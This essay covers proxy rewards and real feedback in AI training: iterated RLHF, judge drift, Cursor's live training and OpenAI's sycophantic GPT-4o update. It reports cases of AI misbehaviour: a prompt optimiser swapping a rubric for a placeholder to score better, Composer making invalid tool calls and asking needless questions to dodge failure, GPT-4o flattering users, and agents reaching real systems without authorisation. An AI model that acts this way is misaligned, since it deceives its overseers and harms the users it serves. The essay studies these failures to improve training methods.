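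The usual check for leaks is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than after. Zhang and Stadie show that this cannot separate leaks from legitimate knowledge, because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier events, which the check would treat as a leak. A sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff is better evidence, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff rules out leaks.

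Filters can also leave a model with too little information. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, a model had to forecast whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and one of the model's searches returned only an article from August 2024. This kind of back-test may therefore understate what a forecaster could do with full access to the day's news. Paleka and colleagues point out that the most reliable test is to collect forecasts on open questions and wait for the outcomes.

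### A forecast is not a resolution

A well-calibrated forecaster could serve as a judge. Suppose it gives an event a 70% chance, and a developer trains a policy to match that figure instead of waiting for the outcome. If events of this kind do happen 70% of the time, the policy learns the right probability, and it learns faster because the target doesn't jump between 0 and 1. If they happen only 60% of the time, the policy still learns 70%, whereas training on the outcomes would pull it towards 60%. The developer needs about 100 such outcomes to detect the error with reasonable confidence, since the observed rate then has a standard error of about 5 points.

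In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a language model scores the forecaster's work against a rubric during training, so the reward does not have to wait for events. The team then tested the forecasts against real outcomes, including those of 126 Polymarket questions from the week of 31 August 2026. A rubric can reward a forecaster for weighing the evidence sensibly, but only the real outcome shows whether the predicted event happened, and events sensibly forecast at 80% still fail to happen one time in five.

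## Combining proxies with real feedback during training

A forecaster can learn from the outcome of an event, but the outcome may take months to arrive. Developers can use a proxy to score most outputs during training and reserve real feedback for keeping the proxy accurate.

### The combined loop

Suppose experts can grade 1,000 of an assistant's answers a week, while training needs millions of scores. The developer fits a judge to the experts' first verdicts and then repeats these steps:

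1. Train the policy against the judge, and stop at a set KL distance from where the round began.
2. Sample answers from the new policy. Choose most of the 1,000 from answers on which the judge is uncertain and from kinds of answer that have only recently begun to earn high scores. Draw the rest at random.
3. Ask the experts to grade these answers.
4. Use the random answers to check whether the policy has really improved. If it has got worse, go back to the previous version.
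5. Refit the judge to all the verdicts so far, and start the next round.

Dyna and VLAW use much the same loop, with a world model instead of the judge. The stopping distance serves the same purpose as short rollouts.

The best distance differs between judges, so the developer has to measure it. One way is to save copies of the policy at several distances in the first round, have experts grade 200 answers from each, and see where the acceptance rate stops rising. With 200 answers, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this method locates the peak only roughly. A shorter distance is safer but needs more rounds to make the same progress, and each round needs new verdicts.

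Developers of chat assistants call this loop iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a policy against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of it with a small policy of 410 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the people comparing answers, and covered 1,000 instructions per round. Over the rounds, the policy's true score rose and overoptimisation shrank. Most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and all still had a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

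Fitting each new reward model to the labels from every round so far worked far better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. This takes more computation but no extra labels. Some of the benefit may come just from having more labels, because by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as a single round's.

Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable because it removed any faults learned in earlier rounds, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on an earlier round's training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A policy that has settled on one kind of answer may no longer produce better answers for a corrected judge to reward.

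### Choosing which answers to query

Online RLHF usually collects comparisons passively, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025). The policy generates pairs of answers to a random prompt, and people compare whatever it produces. Many of these comparisons only confirm what the reward model already predicts.

To find more useful ones, a developer can train several copies of the judge and look for disagreement. Let p be a copy's prediction that an expert will prefer answer A to answer B, and let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty in bits. The amount that the expert's choice should reveal about which copy is right is

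expected information = H(average p) − average of H(p)

| Predictions of four copies | Average p | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 50% | 0.53 bits |

In the second row, all the copies predict that experts will be evenly divided, so one more verdict would not help choose between the copies. In the third row, two of the copies must be badly wrong, and a verdict helps show which.

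*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty to help choose queries. With Google's Gemma language models, the method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF on a fixed set of 200,000. It also updated the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, and added a small positive amount to each training signal, so the choice of queries may explain only part of the reduction in labels. The team expects a million labels to match a billion under ordinary RLHF, but this is an extrapolation. For it to hold, a 50-fold increase in labels would have to improve the new method as much as a 5,000-fold increase would improve ordinary RLHF.

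A judge may also be uncertain about answers that no good policy would give, and labels for these are mostly wasted. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that the ideal labels reduce uncertainty about situations the best policy would reach. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the paper's method, SURE, favours uncertain situations that lead to states with high estimated value. In the paper's experiments, SURE needed fewer labels than competing methods to perform well. Its value estimates still come partly from the proxy, so it could overlook a good option that the proxy underrates.

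Disagreement between copies of the judge also misses mistakes that they all make confidently, so it is worth having experts grade kinds of answer that have recently begun to score well. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers opened with praise for the user's question before a round of training, and 15% do afterwards. Either these answers are better or the judge overvalues praise. Experts can settle this by grading 50 of them and 50 similar answers without the praise. As in an audit of exposure, the developer checks how common a pattern is and how readily the judge accepts it, but does not need to list suspect patterns beforehand.

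### Why some queries must be random

A judge might be wrong about 5% of all answers and 40% of the answers on which it is uncertain. A developer who checked only the uncertain ones against real feedback would think the judge was much worse than it is. The developer also couldn't tell whether the policy had improved, because each round produces a different set of uncertain answers. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's error rate and the policy's performance, and the developer can use it to correct the judge's average score.

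Random queries can also find mistakes that the other two rules would miss, though they are better at catching a mistake that has begun to spread than one that is still rare. If 2% of the policy's answers contain the mistake, 150 random queries have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 14%.

Some test cases should not be used for training. Wahi kept a fixed set of cases hidden from the prompt optimiser. If the pass rate rose on the training cases but not on the fixed set, Wahi's system issued a warning, because the new prompt had probably become too specialised to the training cases.

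Even a fixed set can miss some failures. In an early prototype, a language model was supposed to improve a judge's instructions for rating software from 1 to 5, but it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the testing program recorded a 3 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because the reference ratings averaged close to 3, and the program selected the placeholder as the best version. The error would probably have fallen on hidden cases too, but anyone who read a few of the judge's replies would have seen the problem.

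### How often a judge needs new data

The teams that trained early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 typically collected new preferences every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Paid workers talked to the latest models, and their preferences were used in the next round of training. Meta began with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

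*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) explains one benefit of these rounds. A better policy produces more high-quality answers, so people can compare good answers with very good ones, and the reward model can learn finer distinctions. Workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on a fixed dataset. But the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the comparison does not show how much the fresh data contributed.

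In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how judges perform as the models they judge improve. They divided nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. In each test, a judge had to pick the better of two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. The team trained three judges in three ways on answers from the older group, then tested them on answers from the newer one.

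All nine combinations did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table shows results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a judge on pairs of good and bad verdicts. The last column shows by how much a judge trained only on newer answers outperformed an old judge trained further on them.

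| Judge | Old judge's change in accuracy on newer answers | Gain from training on newer answers instead | Gain over updating the old judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

For two of the three judges, updating therefore worked almost as well as starting again. The largest judge's performance did not hold up consistently better or worse over time than that of the smaller ones.

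In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge was also less accurate on questions it had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. The developer's real queries therefore need to cover new requests as well as new answers to old ones.

Judges may become outdated faster in a training loop than in this study. The newer answers in the study came from models that had not trained against these judges, whereas training in a loop shifts the policy towards answers that its judge overrates. Singh and colleagues also labelled the new data with answer keys, but for tasks such as business advice, each update to the judge needs more expert verdicts.

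A developer can refit the judge when its error on random queries rises, rather than on a fixed schedule. With 200 random queries per round, an increase from 5% to 10% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

### Learning from live users

Developers with a popular product can collect feedback from its users instead of paying graders. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, then

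expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

Cursor's method for training Tab requires user reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to release each update before it can calculate the next one. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per cycle.

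The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases it in about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

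Detecting such small effects requires a lot of data. If half of all edits previously stayed in the code, a relative rise of 2.28% would be about 1.1 percentage points. Each version would need about 15,000 independent edits for that difference to be twice its standard error.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This can happen even though an invalid call earns no reward. Valid attempts at hard tasks usually fail, so training makes them less likely, and invalid calls become more likely as a result. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

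Later, Composer began asking users questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but easier to notice, because users complain when the agent doesn't do its job.

Cursor reported all these gains itself. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an independent version of the accept-or-reject loop. This shows that others can build such a loop, but it does not verify Cursor's results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports outside tests of a later model, Composer 2.5, including an average cost of $0.44 per task in its fast mode. Those tests measure the whole product, so they cannot show how much live training contributed.

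### What can go wrong with real feedback

Cursor could work quickly because it had a great many users, who usually reacted within an hour. A hospital or a catalyst laboratory gets far fewer results and waits longer for each. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to get feedback less often too, as the agents take on tasks that last hours. But they expect that feedback to be clearer, because users will judge finished work.

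Real labels can also contain errors that a training loop then fits. In one of Wahi's projects, a bug in the software that loaded the reviewers' decisions reversed some of them, and the system deleted correct compliance rules from a prompt to match the wrong labels.

Letting a policy learn by acting in the real world can also cause harm. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems without authorisation during both tests and training.

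User ratings create a further problem when users like answers that are bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT in April 2025, that made the model much more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

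An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins, 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering one wins, 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

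More ratings of the same kind would not have solved this. A thumbs-up is real feedback on whether the user liked an answer at that moment, but only a proxy for whether the answer helped. OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what the company cares about, but it takes longer to observe and is harder to trace to a particular answer.

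### How much experience AI will need

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who created Dyna, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They contrast this with *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. For example, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it instead of asking someone who has eaten the cake how it tasted. A system trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

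They also point out that people's reasoning contains mistakes that only experiments can reveal. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and thinking harder in the same terms would not have corrected the mistake.

Silver and Sutton suggest building rewards by combining measurements according to the user's goal. A fitness assistant could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's occasional reports of satisfaction would adjust how much each measurement counts, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

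"Welcome to the Era of Experience," by David Silver and Richard Sutton, leaves room for some proxies. Silver and Sutton expect agents to plan with world models that keep learning from experience, and their examples of grounded rewards include measurements from a materials simulator. One of their main examples of success is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal system that checks proofs exactly. Their list of possible rewards also includes likes, a signal similar to the ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. They argue that developers can often correct a bad reward by trial and error, but they do not claim that this guarantees good behaviour.

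The opposing view is that better simulators and judges will supply most of the training signal, and real feedback will mainly be used to correct and test them. Developers can safely repeat practice runs in a simulator as many times as they like. Live training at Cursor's speed requires millions of users, and even Silver and Sutton accept that trials of a new drug take time.

Current practice gives this view some support. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated environments are still the main way to train coding models and have worked very well. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program, and the program's tests checked the result. GitHub used a grader it designed to train its own edit-suggestion model, partly so that it could use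 large amounts of unlabeled code.

The two views disagree partly about how fast a proxy's errors shrink as developers add data and computing. Suppose the error is proportional to L⁻ᵃ, where L is the number of real labels. Halving the error takes 4 times as many labels if a = 0.5, but 1,024 times as many if a = 0.1. The evidence so far is mixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found larger reward models harder to overoptimise. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate language models share more of their errors, and in Singh's study larger judges did not become outdated more slowly.

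The other disagreement is about how much valuable work has an exact checker. Suppose every task would otherwise need the same number of real queries. If exact checkers cover 80% of tasks, 20% of the queries remain, and learned proxies that save nine-tenths of those would leave 2%. If checkers cover only 20% of tasks, the same proxies would leave 8%.

That share is hard to estimate, as programming shows. Tests can establish that a new feature works, but a programmer may still delete working code because it is hard to read or solves the wrong problem, so coding may be less checkable than it appears. Cursor learns from its users because its simulated environments reproduce the computer much better than they reproduce the person using it.
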